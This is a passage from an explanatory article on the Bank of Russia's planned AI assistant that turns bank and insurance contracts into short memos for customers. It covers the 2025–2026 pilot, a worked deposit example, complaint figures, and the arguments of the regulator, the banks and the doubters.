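# The Bank of Russia's planned AI assistant for consumers of financial products

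## What the Bank of Russia announced in November 2026

The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank and the supervisor of its banks and insurers, is preparing an AI assistant for people who buy financial products. The assistant will read the contract a bank or insurer offers a customer and write a short memo (in Russian, *pamyatka*) on the most important terms. On 13 November 2026, Mikhail Mamuta, a deputy governor of the Bank of Russia, told reporters on the sidelines of the "Focus on the Client" conference that he expected the assistant "from the new year".

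The fullest account of Mamuta's remarks is *Банк России планирует запустить ИИ-помощника в начале 2027 года* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime). Mamuta said that the Bank of Russia was drafting a letter to banks and insurance companies, and that the technical side had to be ready for a rollout by the new year. The letter goes to insurers as well as banks because the assistant will first cover three bank products (deposits, mortgages and credit cards) and one insurance product, kasko, the Russian name for voluntary insurance of one's own car.

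Firms will build the assistant into their own apps and websites, so customers will not have to download anything. It will also be available through what Mamuta called offline channels, presumably branches and sales desks. Сухоруков (2026) adds in *ЦБ готовит запуск ИИ-помощника по выбору финпродуктов*, a report for the business magazine Profile, that the assistant will carry a badge reading "by the Central Bank's methodology". Customers will use the assistant through the seller, but the regulator has checked the instructions it follows when reading a contract.

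The assistant will at first be optional for firms. Mamuta called the arrangement advisory and spoke of a good dialogue with all the banks. According to *ЦБ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, he also said the heads of the largest banks support the plan. He thought the Bank of Russia would test the assistant in this advisory mode for half a year, review the results across a broad customer base, and then "somehow" make the arrangement firmer. He did not rule out a binding requirement.

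Some coverage, such as Интерфакс's *ЦБ рассчитывает на запуск ИИ-помощника для выбора финансовых продуктов с 2027 г* (2026), describes an assistant for *choosing* financial products. Mamuta described a narrower tool that takes a contract, analyses it and produces a summary. He did not describe it comparing different banks' deposits or telling the customer which to take. The assistant could still affect the choice, since a person who has understood a contract may decide not to sign it, but the customer would still have to compare the products and decide.

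### A central bank that also supervises sales

The Bank of Russia describes protecting the ruble as its main function, and the Russian constitution gives it the exclusive right to issue currency. Since 2013 it has also regulated and supervised the financial markets, a role for which it uses the word "mega-regulator". Its *Financial Market Development* page lists banking, insurance, pension savings, collective investments, the securities market, microfinance, stock exchanges and rating agencies as part of this role. Many countries divide these responsibilities among several authorities, whereas the Bank of Russia can write to banks and insurers in the same letter.

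Part of the second job is what regulators call conduct supervision. Unlike the better-known kind of supervision, which checks whether a bank has enough capital to survive, it covers how firms treat their customers, including whether they sell honestly. The Bank of Russia's *Financial Consumer Protection* page explains that the regulator sets rules for firms' dealings with customers and checks that firms follow them. Since 2018 it has had the power to make simulated purchases, much as a mystery shopper does, to catch misconduct at the point of sale. It also examines the contracts that firms use with customers and can advise firms on how to improve them. Until now it has asked firms to write better contracts, whereas the assistant would give customers a guide to the existing contract.

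Mamuta's background is in microfinance, small loans made outside the ordinary banks. According to his official biography, the Bank of Russia's *Mikhail Mamuta*, he became head of its consumer protection service in April 2016 and joined its board of directors in October 2023. Governor Elvira Nabiullina made him a deputy governor from 10 June 2026. According to Interfax's *Mikhail Mamuta promoted to Central Bank of Russia dep governor* (2026), the Bank of Russia was at the same time splitting his old service into two units, both under him. One keeps the consumer protection title, and the other appears in the Bank of Russia's English list of its units as the Conduct Supervision Department.

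The recommendations about the assistant are advisory, so a bank may refuse them. But they come from the official who oversees the supervision of its sales practices, so they carry more weight than recommendations from a trade association would.

### The problem and the tool

Russian officials use two terms whenever they explain why they want such an assistant. One is *mis-selling*, which means selling a financial product by misleading the customer about its nature, cost or risks. For example, a pensioner comes to a bank branch to renew a deposit and leaves with a life insurance policy that has an investment element, believing it is a deposit with a better rate. The papers may be in order and the policy may suit someone else, but this is still mis-selling because the seller misled the pensioner about the product.

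*Information asymmetry* is a wider notion from economics: the seller knows much more about the product than the buyer does. Even a scrupulous bank has this advantage when its lawyers draft a forty-page contract that the customer has perhaps ten minutes to read. Mis-selling exploits the asymmetry, but the asymmetry also does harm without any deceit, when a customer misses a clause. Mamuta presents the assistant as a remedy. He calls its memos "equidistant" from all the firms in the market, meaning that they neither favour nor disadvantage any firm, a claim that needs separate examination. The FinTech Association, the industry body on whose platform the pilot ran, also hopes for less mis-selling and fewer complaints, according to CNews' *На площадке АФТ успешно завершен пилот по анализу условий финансовых продуктов* (2026).

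The second hope is harder to fulfil than the first. A pensioner can learn from a memo based on the contract that the document in front of her is an insurance policy, but the memo cannot include what the salesperson has just told her. It helps against mis-selling only if she reads it, notices that it contradicts the sales talk, and believes the memo.

The officials mostly call the tool just "AI", but they describe a *large language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read a document and write about it. The chatbots that people now use every day run on models of this type. A *prompt* is the instruction that the model receives in ordinary words, such as a request to list every fee in a contract and the event that triggers each one. A different prompt can produce a very different summary of the same contract, so whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of control over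 what the customer sees. This is why Mamuta stresses that the assistant will work from verified prompts, whose wording the Bank of Russia has checked and approved.

### The first four products

A *deposit* is money that a customer places with a bank, usually for a fixed term, to earn interest. A *mortgage* is a long-term loan for buying a home, secured by the home, so a borrower who stops paying can lose it. A *credit card* lets its holder borrow repeatedly up to a set limit, commonly with no interest on purchases repaid within a set period. *Kasko* is insurance against damage to the owner's own car or its theft, unlike Russia's compulsory motor insurance, which covers harm to other people.

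The most important thing for a customer to know differs by product. With a deposit, it may be that the advertised rate lasts only for the first few months or applies only to customers who spend a certain amount on the bank's card. A mortgage borrower may face a higher rate after dropping an insurance policy that came with the loan. Credit card cash withdrawals often fall outside the interest-free period. With a kasko policy, the costly surprises tend to be the exclusions, the circumstances in which the insurer pays nothing, and the owner may learn of them only after an accident. Customers can in principle work out the costs of the first three products in advance, whereas kasko exclusions concern an event that may never happen, which makes them a different kind of information to put in a short memo.

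Mamuta told the news agency RIA Novosti that the memo will be a note, which the customer receives together with the product, on the additional or special conditions "that affect the final result" (ПРАЙМ, *Банковский ИИ-помощник находится на завершающем этапе, заявил Мамута*, 27 November 2026). This description is broad enough to cover all four.

### What is decided and what is only expected

On 27 November, Mamuta said that development was in its final stage after a year of thorough piloting. The pilot began in 2025 with ten banks, according to ПРАЙМ, or eleven companies, according to the FinTech Association. The Bank of Russia was preparing for the assistant to appear in 2027 in apps and every other channel through which banks and insurers sell to the public. Other market participants, which Mamuta did not name, would follow later. These could plausibly include online marketplaces for financial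 products, since he had spoken at a legal forum earlier in 2026 of contracts with financial organisations "and platforms".

On the same day he gave the state news agency TASS his reason for the project. Life.ru's *Мелкий шрифт больше не помеха* (2026) reports him as saying that the financial market develops so fast that people do not always have time to understand new products, which raises the risk of mistakes. This is a slightly odd argument for a tool that starts with long-established products such as deposits and mortgages. A better reason to start with these four is probably that very many people buy them and their conditions have grown complicated.

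The Bank of Russia appears to have settled the design: a memo on the contract, prompts it has approved, four products to begin with, a place inside the firms' own channels, and a voluntary stage before any obligation. Mamuta said on 13 November that the assistant will have these features, and his later remarks are consistent with that. However, the public has only his spoken answers to reporters and the industry's account of the pilot. The letter of recommendation will be the first document in which banks and insurers can read what the regulator is asking of them. It will not bind them, because such a letter is not one of the formal acts through which the Bank of Russia makes binding rules.

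The start date is an expectation, and it is less specific than some headlines suggest. In reports of the same 13 November conversation, ПРАЙМ and Парламентская газета wrote "early 2027", Интерфакс wrote "from 2027", and *ЦБ ждет появления ИИ-помощника для потребителей в 2027 году* (Ведомости, 2026) gave only the year. These versions are compatible, but a reader who sees only "early 2027" will expect the assistant in January. Two weeks later Mamuta used the broader wording, telling one agency "next year" and the other "in 2027".

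Even if the technology is ready, banks need time to turn it into a service that customers can use. On 13 November, seven weeks before the new year, the Bank of Russia was still drafting the letter. A bank that receives it has to decide whether to take part, fit the assistant into its app, test it there and train its branch staff. The firms from the pilot have a head start over the others. A staggered rollout over the first months of 2027 therefore looks more likely than a single launch day, though Mamuta has not described it in those terms.

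Ferra.ru's *ЦБ в июле представит результаты теста ИИ-помощника* (2026) reports Mamuta saying in June that everything was going to plan, several thousand people had taken part in the testing, and the regulator would present the results in early July. The FinTech Association announced a successful pilot on 2 October. The regulator may well have shown results to the industry before then, so this is weak evidence of a delay, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a date given in passing at a conference.

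What follows the voluntary stage is even less certain. If the assistant starts in January, six months of testing would end around July 2027, and a later start would push everything back. Mamuta has not said which results would persuade the Bank of Russia to write a rule. Nor has he specified, beyond the word "somehow", whether such a rule would require firms to offer the memo, show it to every customer before signature, or do something else.

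The Bank of Russia's newest statement on AI and financial consumers is about general-purpose AI assistants, which Russians can already consult about a loan or an investment, rather than the assistant it plans. In its Financial Stability Review for the second and third quarters of 2026, the regulator warns that general-purpose assistants can give people false information and bear no responsibility for the consequences, and that advertising inside them can promote financial products covertly. ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ назвал риски от использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026) reported the review on 4 December. These concerns help to explain why the Bank of Russia would want a supervised alternative. As of 5 December 2026, there was no news that the letter had gone out, or that any bank or insurer had switched on the planned assistant for its customers.

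## How the assistant is meant to work and what the pilot tested

The assistant is meant to turn a contract into a memo for the customer. A large language model will process the contract using the verified prompts, and the customer will receive the resulting memo together with the product. Mamuta described this process at the legal forum earlier in 2026 and has kept to that description since. Recalling those remarks, ПРАЙМ reports that the assistant will use AI that the regulator has checked. The Bank of Russia's approval may therefore cover the language model as well as the prompts, though Mamuta has not explained what checking a model would involve.

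As Mamuta describes it, the assistant uses prompts written in advance and produces a summary, so it need not be a chatbot that answers questions. People who would not know what to ask get the same help as people who would. But a customer with an unusual worry, such as what happens to her deposit if she dies, depends on whoever wrote the prompts having thought of it.

### What the verified prompts control

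A prompt for deposits might look like this (the wording is invented): "List every interest rate in the contract, with the period and conditions for each. Calculate the interest for the full term. Explain what the customer receives on early withdrawal. Give the clause number for every statement." A lawyer at the regulator can read this in a minute and judge whether it covers the right things. If each bank wrote its own prompt, a bank could ask for the product's main benefits, and the memo would become an advertisement even if every sentence in it were true.

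The prompts presumably differ between products. The deposit prompt above would be no use for a kasko policy, where the model has to look for exclusions, the part of the damage the owner pays for, and duties after an accident, such as reporting it by a deadline.

Approving a prompt does not settle what the memos will say, because two language models can summarize the same contract differently from the same prompt, and one model can word its answer differently on a second run. Developers also replace their models with newer versions, sometimes several times a year. To know what customers will see, the Bank of Russia would have to test each prompt with a specific version of a model and repeat the test after every update. It may intend to do this, but that is hard to tell from Mamuta's mention of verifying prompts alone.

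### An invented deposit

In an invented example, a bank advertises a 12-month deposit at 16%, and a customer puts in 100,000 rubles. One clause of the contract limits the 16% rate to the first three months and sets a rate of 10% for the other nine. Under another clause, several pages later, the bank recalculates all the interest at 0.1% a year if the customer withdraws the money early.

With simple interest, where the bank pays interest only on the original sum, a customer who waits for the full term earns the following.

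| Period | Annual rate | Calculation | Interest, rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 16% | 100,000 × 0.16 × 3/12 | 4,000 |
| Other 9 months | 10% | 100,000 × 0.10 × 9/12 | 7,500 |
| Full 12 months | 11.5% on average | 4,000 + 7,500 | 11,500 |

A customer who relied on the advertisement expected 16,000 rubles but gets 4,500 less, because the advertised rate applied for only a quarter of the term.

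The early withdrawal clause makes things worse. A customer who notices the drop to 10% may plan to collect three months of interest at 16% and then move her money to another bank. Under that clause she would get 100,000 × 0.001 × 3/12, or 25 rubles, instead of 4,000. If she left after six months, she would get 50 rubles instead of 6,500. Neither clause looks alarming by itself, and a hurried reader could understand both without noticing their combined effect.

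A good memo for this deposit could be very short:

> What to pay attention to
>
> The 16% rate applies only for the first three months. After that the rate is 10%.
>
> If you keep 100,000 rubles in the deposit for all 12 months, you will earn 11,500 rubles, or 11.5% for the year.
>
> If you withdraw the money early, you will lose almost all the interest, including the interest for the first three months. If you withdrew it after three months, you would receive 25 rubles in interest, not 4,000.

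To make the first point, the model only has to find and restate a clause. The second requires arithmetic, and the third requires arithmetic and combining two distant clauses. The memo leaves out state deposit insurance, which works the same way at every bank that takes household deposits, and it does not advise the customer to go elsewhere. A deposit that pays 11.5% may still be the best one on offer.

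A weaker memo might contain the line "interest rate: 10% to 16%, depending on the period". This is accurate, but it would tell most readers little more than the advertisement did. By Mamuta's own criterion, the effect on the final result, the fuller version is better. It is unclear whether real memos will include a total in rubles, and for deposits this is probably the most important open question about their content.

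If every bank's memo included the average rate for the full term, calculated in the same way, customers could compare memos directly. This may be what Парламентская газета meant by a tool that simplifies the choice of banking products. Mamuta appears to expect real help with choosing to come later. In *ИИ в будущем будет помогать людям с выбором банка, заявили в ЦБ* (2026), ПРАЙМ reported on 2 July his view that AI will in future help people choose a bank, with the Bank of Russia watching for manipulation.

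### Standard terms or the customer's own contract

The second point in the invented memo depends on a number specific to one customer, 100,000 rubles. Officials have not made clear whether the assistant will have such numbers. It could analyse a bank's standard terms and produce one memo per product, or analyse each customer's contract and produce a new memo each time.

The choice matters more because Russian contracts often come in two parts. A consumer loan contract, including one for a credit card, consists of general terms that the lender sets for all borrowers and individual terms, such as the rate and the limit, for the particular borrower. A memo based on the general terms alone would lack the borrower's own rate. The kasko policy that a car owner signs may be only a few pages long and refer to the insurer's separate rules, which contain many of the exclusions. If the assistant received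 only the policy, its memo could omit the exclusions that would cost the owner the most.

Mamuta seems to mean the customer's own contract, since he talks of the assistant reading "the contract" and of a person receiving the memo with the product. The FinTech Association describes complex, multi-page contracts becoming a convenient memo, which fits either interpretation.

There is a good case for starting with standard terms. A bank with a dozen deposits would need a dozen memos, and its lawyers could read them all before any customer did. The Bank of Russia could inspect them too. However, these memos could give the result only as a percentage or for a round sum. A memo based on an individual contract would fit the customer exactly, but probably nobody would check it before she read it. The model would also have to process personal information that banks must keep secret, so the location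 of the computers running it would be a legal as well as a technical question.

### Who runs the model

Each bank and insurer could run a model on its own servers or rent one from a developer, or the FinTech Association or the Bank of Russia could run a single service for everyone. Placing the assistant inside the firms' apps and websites determines where the customer sees the memo but not who runs the model, since an app can display text produced on another computer.

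It is unclear whether financial firms would run their own assistants or use a shared one. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks in the financial system, the Bank of Russia suggested giving more attention to AI services that "help clarify the terms of complex financial products". It listed them among the practices of financial institutions, which suggests that firms would run their own. But on 13 November Mamuta told reporters that nobody would have the kind of advantage a firm could gain by using its own built-in system, according to ПРАЙМ, which sounds more like a shared service. The two statements are compatible if each firm runs the same approved model with the same approved prompts, though Mamuta has not described such an arrangement.

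Even with a verified prompt, the operator decides which files go into the model, which version of the model is used, and whether anyone edits the memo before the customer sees it. A kasko insurer could follow the approved prompt exactly and still supply the policy without the rules. This might happen by accident, for example if someone setting up the system connected it to the wrong folder.

The timing of the memo is also uncertain. Life.ru reports that people will use the assistant when taking out one of the four products, so presumably before they sign. Mamuta's phrase "together with the product" could also mean a sheet of paper handed over with the signed contract. After signing, the customer in the invented deposit example could cancel the same day and lose only a day's interest, but a mortgage borrower who has already bought the flat has no comparable way to back out.

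### How the pilot was set up

Before the pilot began in 2025, the Bank of Russia's consumer protection service had carried out a behavioural study of how consumers assess consumer loan contracts. It published the report, *Оценка потребителями договора потребительского кредита (займа)*, in February 2025. The regulator therefore already had some experience of testing documents on their intended readers.

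The Bank of Russia and the FinTech Association ran the pilot together, with one track for each of the four products the assistant will cover first. According to the Association's account in CNews, participants created and tested AI solutions that turned long contracts into the memo "What to pay attention to". So the pilot was at least partly a trial of several tools, and the assistant planned for 2027 may be one of them, a combination of them, or something built later.

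The pilot tested six language models, including Alice AI, YandexGPT Pro and GigaChat. Alice AI and YandexGPT Pro are both available through the AI platform of the Russian technology company Yandex. They come from the same developer, so the six models are not six independent attempts. GigaChat comes from the group of Sber, Russia's largest bank, and this connection bears on the question of neutrality.

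Trying the same task on several models could show whether the choice of model matters. If all six wrote equally good memos from the same prompts, the Bank of Russia could let each firm pick a model and still promise customers much the same quality. If one model did well on deposits but badly on kasko exclusions, the regulator would have to prescribe a model for each product or set a minimum standard. The Association announced that the pilot succeeded, but that alone does not show which of these happened, and Mamuta has not said which model or models the assistant will use.

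### What the testers could show

Mamuta told RIA Novosti that the pilot had several aims. One was to check whether the information was understandable and accessible, so the organisers brought in customers of different ages and levels of education. Another was to check whether the system was technically ready to produce the memos. He said the pilot also served to involve the market through a dialogue between firms, the regulator and consumers (ПРАЙМ).

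Ferra.ru, citing TASS, reported that the several thousand testers included "ordinary users", which implies that some were not. The others may have been bank employees or specialists, whose opinion of a memo is useful for other reasons but is poor evidence that a pensioner would understand it. Mamuta did not break the number down.

Several thousand people is a respectable number for this type of test. If, for example, 3,000 took part and the organisers divided them equally between the four products, each product would have 750 testers. If those testers were a random sample of customers, the estimated share who understood the memo would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Estimates by age and education would be rougher, but large differences between groups would still be visible.

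Much more depends on what the organisers asked. The easy method is to show people a memo and ask whether it is clear, but people tend to say yes to a short text in plain language even when they have misunderstood it. A stricter method is to ask a question with a right answer, such as how many rubles the invented deposit will earn in a year, and count the people who reply 11,500. An even stricter method would be to give a randomly chosen group of testers the memo and the rest only the contract, then compare their answers. Only the last method can show that the memo improved understanding, because some people would have worked out the answer from the contract anyway. Mamuta's remarks about the pilot do not indicate which method it used. Even a clear gain in understanding would not show that people go on to make better choices, a question that a separate body of research on disclosure examines.

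None of these methods tests whether the memo is correct. A version of the invented memo that listed 16% for all 12 months would be clearer than the true one, and testers who had not read the contract would probably like it more. To find that error, someone has to compare the memo with the contract clause by clause. A test of correctness therefore depends on the number of contracts and how carefully lawyers or other specialists checked the memos, not on the number of testers.

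Mamuta's second aim, technical readiness, may have included such checks. It may instead have meant something simpler, such as that the system accepts a contract in the usual file formats and returns a memo of the right length within a few seconds. If the organisers did check accuracy, they would have needed a fairly large set of contracts. A system that makes a serious mistake in 3% of its memos would still produce 100 memos without one about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At a 3% error rate, a million customers would receive 30,000 faulty memos. Tests of language models on other documents give some idea of what error rates to expect, but they cannot replace a count of errors from this pilot, with its own prompts and Russian contracts.

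### Ten participants or eleven

The count of ten banks and the FinTech Association's count of eleven companies may both be right. On 13 November Mamuta referred to the ten largest players in the financial market (ПРАЙМ), a wider category than banks. The Association referred to leading companies of the Russian fintech market (CNews), which could include a technology firm that supplied a model.

It is a little unlikely that the participants were ten banks and nobody else, because the pilot had a kasko track and insurers write those policies. A bank could, however, have contributed the contracts of an insurer in its own group. A count of eleven could mean ten banks and one insurer, ten financial firms and one developer, or ten firms at the start and one that joined later.

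Who took part in the pilot matters more than whether there were ten or eleven participants. If they were the largest banks, as Mamuta's phrase suggests, the pilot gives little evidence of how a small regional bank would manage, with fewer programmers and perhaps untidier contracts. The number of insurers also matters, because if there was only one, the kasko track tested the assistant on a single company's way of writing exclusions.

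### "Successfully completed"

CNews carried two versions of the Association's announcement on 2 October 2026, less than an hour and a half apart, both with "successfully completed" in the headline. The later version opens with the statement that the pilot confirmed the hypothesis that AI is *applicable* to producing a short memo with all the key terms of a complex financial product. Further down, the same text describes the hypothesis under test as one about the *effectiveness* of AI in analysing terms. The press office may have treated the two words as synonyms, but the claim it put first is weaker, since a tool can be applicable to a job without doing it well.

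The Association promises more complete information than Mamuta does. It writes that customers get all the necessary information about the product and need not fear missing important conditions or exclusions. Mamuta has promised a note on what to pay attention to, so customers still have a reason to read the contract. The Association's claim would be true only if the memos almost never omit anything important, and customers who believe it have less reason to check.

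"Successfully completed" is good evidence that the basic sequence works, meaning that models received real types of contract and produced memos the organisers considered usable. The Bank of Russia also drafted its letter of recommendation after seeing the results, which is some evidence that the memos were not full of mistakes. But the organisers were judging their own work, and the phrase doesn't show what they would have counted as a failure. It is not evidence of any particular level of accuracy, or of how much better customers understood their contracts.

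Searches of the Russian press up to 5 December 2026 did not find the results promised for July, a list of participants, or any figures on accuracy or comprehension. The Association or the Bank of Russia may have published them on its own website or shown them only to the firms involved.

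## The main views: the regulator, the financial firms and the doubters

No accuracy figures from the pilot are public, so each group has to argue from other evidence. The Bank of Russia can point to its complaint statistics, the banks to their own assistants, and the doubters to surveys of Russians who asked AI about money.

### The Bank of Russia's case

Mamuta argues that financial products change faster than people can learn about them, and that a standardised memo for all firms reduces information asymmetry. On 27 November he said the assistant would help people understand "the key features and risks" of the main financial products, Life.ru reported.

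A bank sells mortgages every day, but most people take out only one or two in their lives, so they have little chance to learn from earlier mistakes. Sellers also change which products they push. Since 1 January 2026 ordinary investors have been unable to buy investment life insurance, which a pensioner could easily mistake for a deposit. Yet in late November Anasyeva and Gromov (2026), in the Известия (Izvestia) newspaper article *Вклад в мешке*, described customers who come to a bank for a deposit and leave with insurance, a long-term savings plan, fund units or a brokerage account. A customer whose friends have warned her about life insurance may not be wary of a savings plan.

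This is probably the best argument for the assistant. Leaflets about bad products go out of date, but a tool that reads the customer's own contract can deal with a product nobody has warned about. However, the first four products the assistant will cover include none of the substitutes that Anasyeva and Gromov list. A customer who asked for a deposit and signed up for a savings plan would get no memo on the plan until the Bank of Russia extended the assistant to it. She could notice that the deposit memo was missing, but that is a lot to expect.

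Mamuta also believes that Russians have become more careful with money, and cites the self-imposed ban on loans as an example. Since March 2025 people have been able to add this ban to their credit history through the state services portal, so that a fraudster cannot borrow in their name. About 30 million had done so by June 2026, according to Life.ru. This is good evidence that Russians will use free, simple protection from the state. It is weaker evidence that they will use memos, because the ban takes a few minutes to set up and then keeps working, whereas a customer has to read a new memo for each contract.

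The Bank of Russia has previously sent firms advisory letters about informing customers incompletely or in convoluted language. In August 2025 it sent recommendations to banks that were blocking transfers and cards to stop fraud without telling customers why, or how to lift the restriction. Mamuta later said that most banks were following the advice, according to the Bank of Russia's *Number of complaints about tied selling of services decreases by over 30%* (2026). If that is right, a recommendation may be enough to get the assistant into most large banks. However, his assessment rests on the regulator's own monitoring, and a bank has more to lose by pointing out the worst clause in a product it wants to sell than by explaining a blocked card.

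### Mis-selling in the complaint figures

The latest separate figure for mis-selling is for 2024, when the number of cases more than halved. The Bank of Russia's *Number of complaints about misselling and bundling of additional services decreases* (2025) dates the decline from 2023, when the regulator gained the power to suspend sales by firms that broke the rules on informing people. The regulator also changed its method in 2024 and now counts a mis-selling complaint within the sector of the firm concerned, according to its annual complaints report for that year, *Отчет о работе с обращениями*. This may be why the report for 2025 has no separate figure for mis-selling.

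For later periods, the closest substitutes are complaints about *tied selling*, where a lender makes the customer buy an extra service with a loan, and complaints about the products that sellers most often misrepresented. The 2026 figures come from the Bank of Russia's *Complaints against banks and insurers decrease* (2026), ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ за 9 месяцев получил 323,2 тысячи жалоб от потребителей финансовых услуг* (2026) and mskagency.ru's *Число жалоб в ЦБ от потребителей финуслуг выросло на 8%*.

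| Period | All complaints | Change on a year earlier | Complaints closest to mis-selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 338,000 | +3.9% | Mis-selling: down by more than half |
| 2025 | 391,700 | +15.9% | Tied selling with consumer loans: down 31% |
| January–March 2026 | 102,100 | +8.1% | Life insurance: down 41.5% |
| January–September 2026 | 323,200 | +15.4% | Investment life insurance: down by half; refunds for add-on services: up noticeably |

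Complaint totals are a poor guide to how honestly firms sell. In 2025 most of the growth came from customers whose banks had refused a transaction or blocked a card. In the first nine months of 2026 the growth came mainly from repeat complaints and matters outside the regulator's remit. Without these the increase was 8%, mostly because of microfinance lenders, and complaints against banks rose by only 1.3% (ПРАЙМ).

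Tied selling seems to have got worse again in 2026. Stroiteleva and Kolobova (2026), in *Лишнее бремя*, also for Известия, reported that complaints about banks imposing extra services on borrowers doubled in the first half of the year. One customer had paid 370,000 rubles for "priority service". In its nine-month summary, the Bank of Russia also reported a rise in complaints about refunds for such services, half of them against a single bank (mskagency.ru). The two categories are not identical, but one bank's conduct may explain much of the doubling. The number of complaints was also low to begin with, since the shares in the 2025 report imply about 1,300 that year about tied selling with consumer loans.

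The first four products account for a modest share of all complaints. In 2025 about 8,700 complaints concerned deposits, 16,700 mortgages and 1,500 kasko, together 7% of the total. Complaints about credit cards, the fourth product, are not reported separately. Adding all complaints about consumer loans, bank cards and cash machines would raise the share to about 20%, but that is an upper limit, since the largest group of consumer loan complaints was about trouble with repayment. Fewer still are the complaints that a memo could most directly prevent. In 2024 about 4% of consumer loan complaints concerned inadequate information and 3% disagreement with the terms of a signed contract, about 2,400 complaints in total.

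This doesn't refute Mamuta's case, because people complain only about what they notice. A depositor who earns less than the advertised rate may never notice, in which case she won't appear in the complaint statistics. Complaints could even rise at first if the memos drew attention to clauses that customers used to miss.

The earlier fall in mis-selling is a harder problem for Mamuta. The regulator credits its power to stop sales, and complaints about investment life insurance halved once ordinary investors could no longer buy it. The power to stop sales did concern information, since the regulator could use it when sellers failed to inform people. But it worked by threatening the seller, whereas the memo leaves it to the customer to act.

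### The financial firms' case

Banks generally think regulators should not regulate AI strictly while it is still developing. The Association of Banks of Russia, the main body representing the country's banks, held its eighth congress in May 2026. There, representatives of the largest banks agreed with Bank of Russia officials and members of both houses of parliament that AI regulation should stay flexible at the current stage (Ferra.ru).

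Presumably, the concern is that a rule written around one language model, or one way of using it, could soon force banks to keep an inferior tool. A bank that finds a better way to explain a mortgage should be free to use it without waiting for an amendment. But the agreement was about AI in general, and "flexible" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept. The Bank of Russia was also a party to it, so the congress is not evidence of a dispute between the banks and the regulator. Mamuta's advisory letter fits the agreement well, but a binding rule after six months might not.

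The banks can also point to their own work on AI assistants. On 4 December CNews reported that Sber was testing one in its SberBank Online app that will forecast a customer's large expenses and help reduce them. Tochka, a bank for small businesses, is working on assistants for entrepreneurs, which its AI director discussed in *Александр Ионов* (2026), an interview with the newspaper Ведомости.

A third example, closer to the Bank of Russia's project, is an AI agent that answers questions about credit card debt, described in Sber's presentation *AI агент по вопросам задолженности кредитных карт*. The agent runs on Sber's GigaChat 2 Max and both helps staff to answer customers and speaks to customers directly when they phone. Sber reports that it replies on average 14 times faster than an employee, who used to take from six minutes to two days. The presentation has no figure for how often the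 answers are right.

Sber calls the credit card one of the most complex bank products because interest-free periods work differently at each bank, there is no repayment schedule, and the amount due changes from month to month and can include fees as well as interest. Customers therefore ask why they paid a fee, or why their own calculation of the payment was wrong. They cannot find the answers in a common memo listing the main contract terms, because the answers depend on what they bought and when. Sber's agent can answer these questions because the bank has the account data. This ability to explain a product as the customer actually uses it is the firms' strongest argument.

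However, the same presentation supports the regulator's view. Sber advertises the card's interest-free period as easy to understand, yet one of the usual customer questions it lists is why the period doesn't apply to all transactions. The answer is in the contract, and a memo could give it before the customer signs, whereas Sber's agent gives it afterwards, when the customer may already have paid the interest. Sber says it has 54% of the credit card market, so it receives a large share of such questions in Russia.

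A bank could reasonably want both kinds of assistant, but they differ in who decides what the customer is told. A bank writes the instructions for its own assistant, so the assistant can answer customers' questions without raising the ones they should have asked. The regulator's prompts would take that choice away from the bank within a single memo.

### Whether the banks support the project

Mamuta says that the heads of the largest banks support the assistant, but neither Парламентская газета nor ПРАЙМ nor Life.ru quotes a banker. Bank heads also have reasons to agree when the Bank of Russia asks, because it supervises their banks.

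The closest thing to an industry endorsement is the FinTech Association's announcement of the pilot. The Association expects the memo to reduce complaints, help people choose products and considerably improve their financial literacy (CNews). But the Bank of Russia helped found the Association and ran the pilot with it, so the Association's enthusiasm is not independent evidence of what the banks think.

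The financial firms' conduct is better evidence of their views than their statements are. Those in the pilot gave staff time to it for about a year, which suggests that they at least didn't think the idea absurd. But they may also have wanted to influence the prompts before the Bank of Russia fixed them, which would be a reason to take part even if they disliked the project.

Large banks may well support an advisory assistant. Customers who understood their deposit at the start should make fewer angry calls later, and a badge with the central bank's name might reassure them. A bank with simple terms also gains if every competitor has to show its own. Support for a requirement to offer the assistant is less certain, particularly among firms that earn a lot from conditions customers overlook. The clearest test will be how many banks switch the assistant on during the voluntary stage and how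 easy they make it to find.

### The doubters' case

The November reports of Mamuta's remarks quote no opponent of the project. The doubts come from wider debates about people taking financial advice from AI and about the contracts banks write.

Matyushenkov (2026), a political scientist with a law degree, sets out the first in *ИИ в личных финансах*, a commentary for the website Актуальные комментарии. He cites a finding by VTsIOM, a state-owned pollster, that almost a third of Russians had asked AI for financial advice at least once in the past year. He finds this understandable because many people know little about credit or taxes and cannot afford an adviser, while an AI system will explain a loan contract in ordinary language for little or nothing. He thinks the danger begins when people treat the answer as a professional opinion. The system may use outdated data, misread the terms of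 a particular product, or state a wrong conclusion confidently, and people who have stopped checking its answers won't notice.

He also writes that AI often explains a product well but may not have the information it needs to recommend one, which includes the person's income, debts, aims and willingness to take risks.

Matyushenkov does not discuss the Bank of Russia's assistant, and some of his worries apply to it less than to a general chatbot. The assistant will work from the contract, so it will rely less on old data, and Mamuta has said it will give a summary rather than a recommendation. It could still misread a clause. People may also be more likely to trust it too much, because chatbot users usually know that nobody has vouched for the answer, whereas the memo will carry the central bank's name. Matyushenkov also thinks that a firm that builds AI into its services must be responsible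 for the quality of the information, which matters for deciding who pays for errors.

The VTsIOM figure measures use of AI, not over-reliance on it. If the survey question was as broad as Matyushenkov describes, someone who asked AI once in a year how a deposit differs from a savings account would count. He gives neither the sample nor the exact wording. He fears that trust in AI makes people less cautious, but he also writes that it leads some depositors to compare more offers and some borrowers to study loan terms more closely. He has no data for either effect.

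The other survey figure is less reliable. m24.ru's *Невыгодная инвестиция?* (2026), an article of 23 July from a Moscow news channel, reports in its summary that 46% of Russians are disappointed with AI's financial recommendations. The summary cites only "a survey", without giving the pollster, sample or question. The 46% more likely refers to people who had tried such advice than to all Russians, since VTsIOM found that fewer than a third had sought it. If so, and if the two surveys asked about roughly the same thing, about one Russian in seven has been disappointed (0.46 × 0.32 ≈ 0.15).

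Disappointment could mean that the advice was wrong, or only that it was vague or did not make someone richer. It also partly weakens the doubters' case, because people who have been disappointed by AI are less likely to trust it blindly. Some of them may ignore the memo even when it is accurate, which would also be a problem for the Bank of Russia, but the opposite of over-reliance.

The Bank of Russia shares some of these doubts and has warned of false information and hidden advertising in general-purpose assistants. Unlike the doubters, it thinks approved prompts and a narrow task solve enough of the problem.

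### Explaining a bad term or removing it

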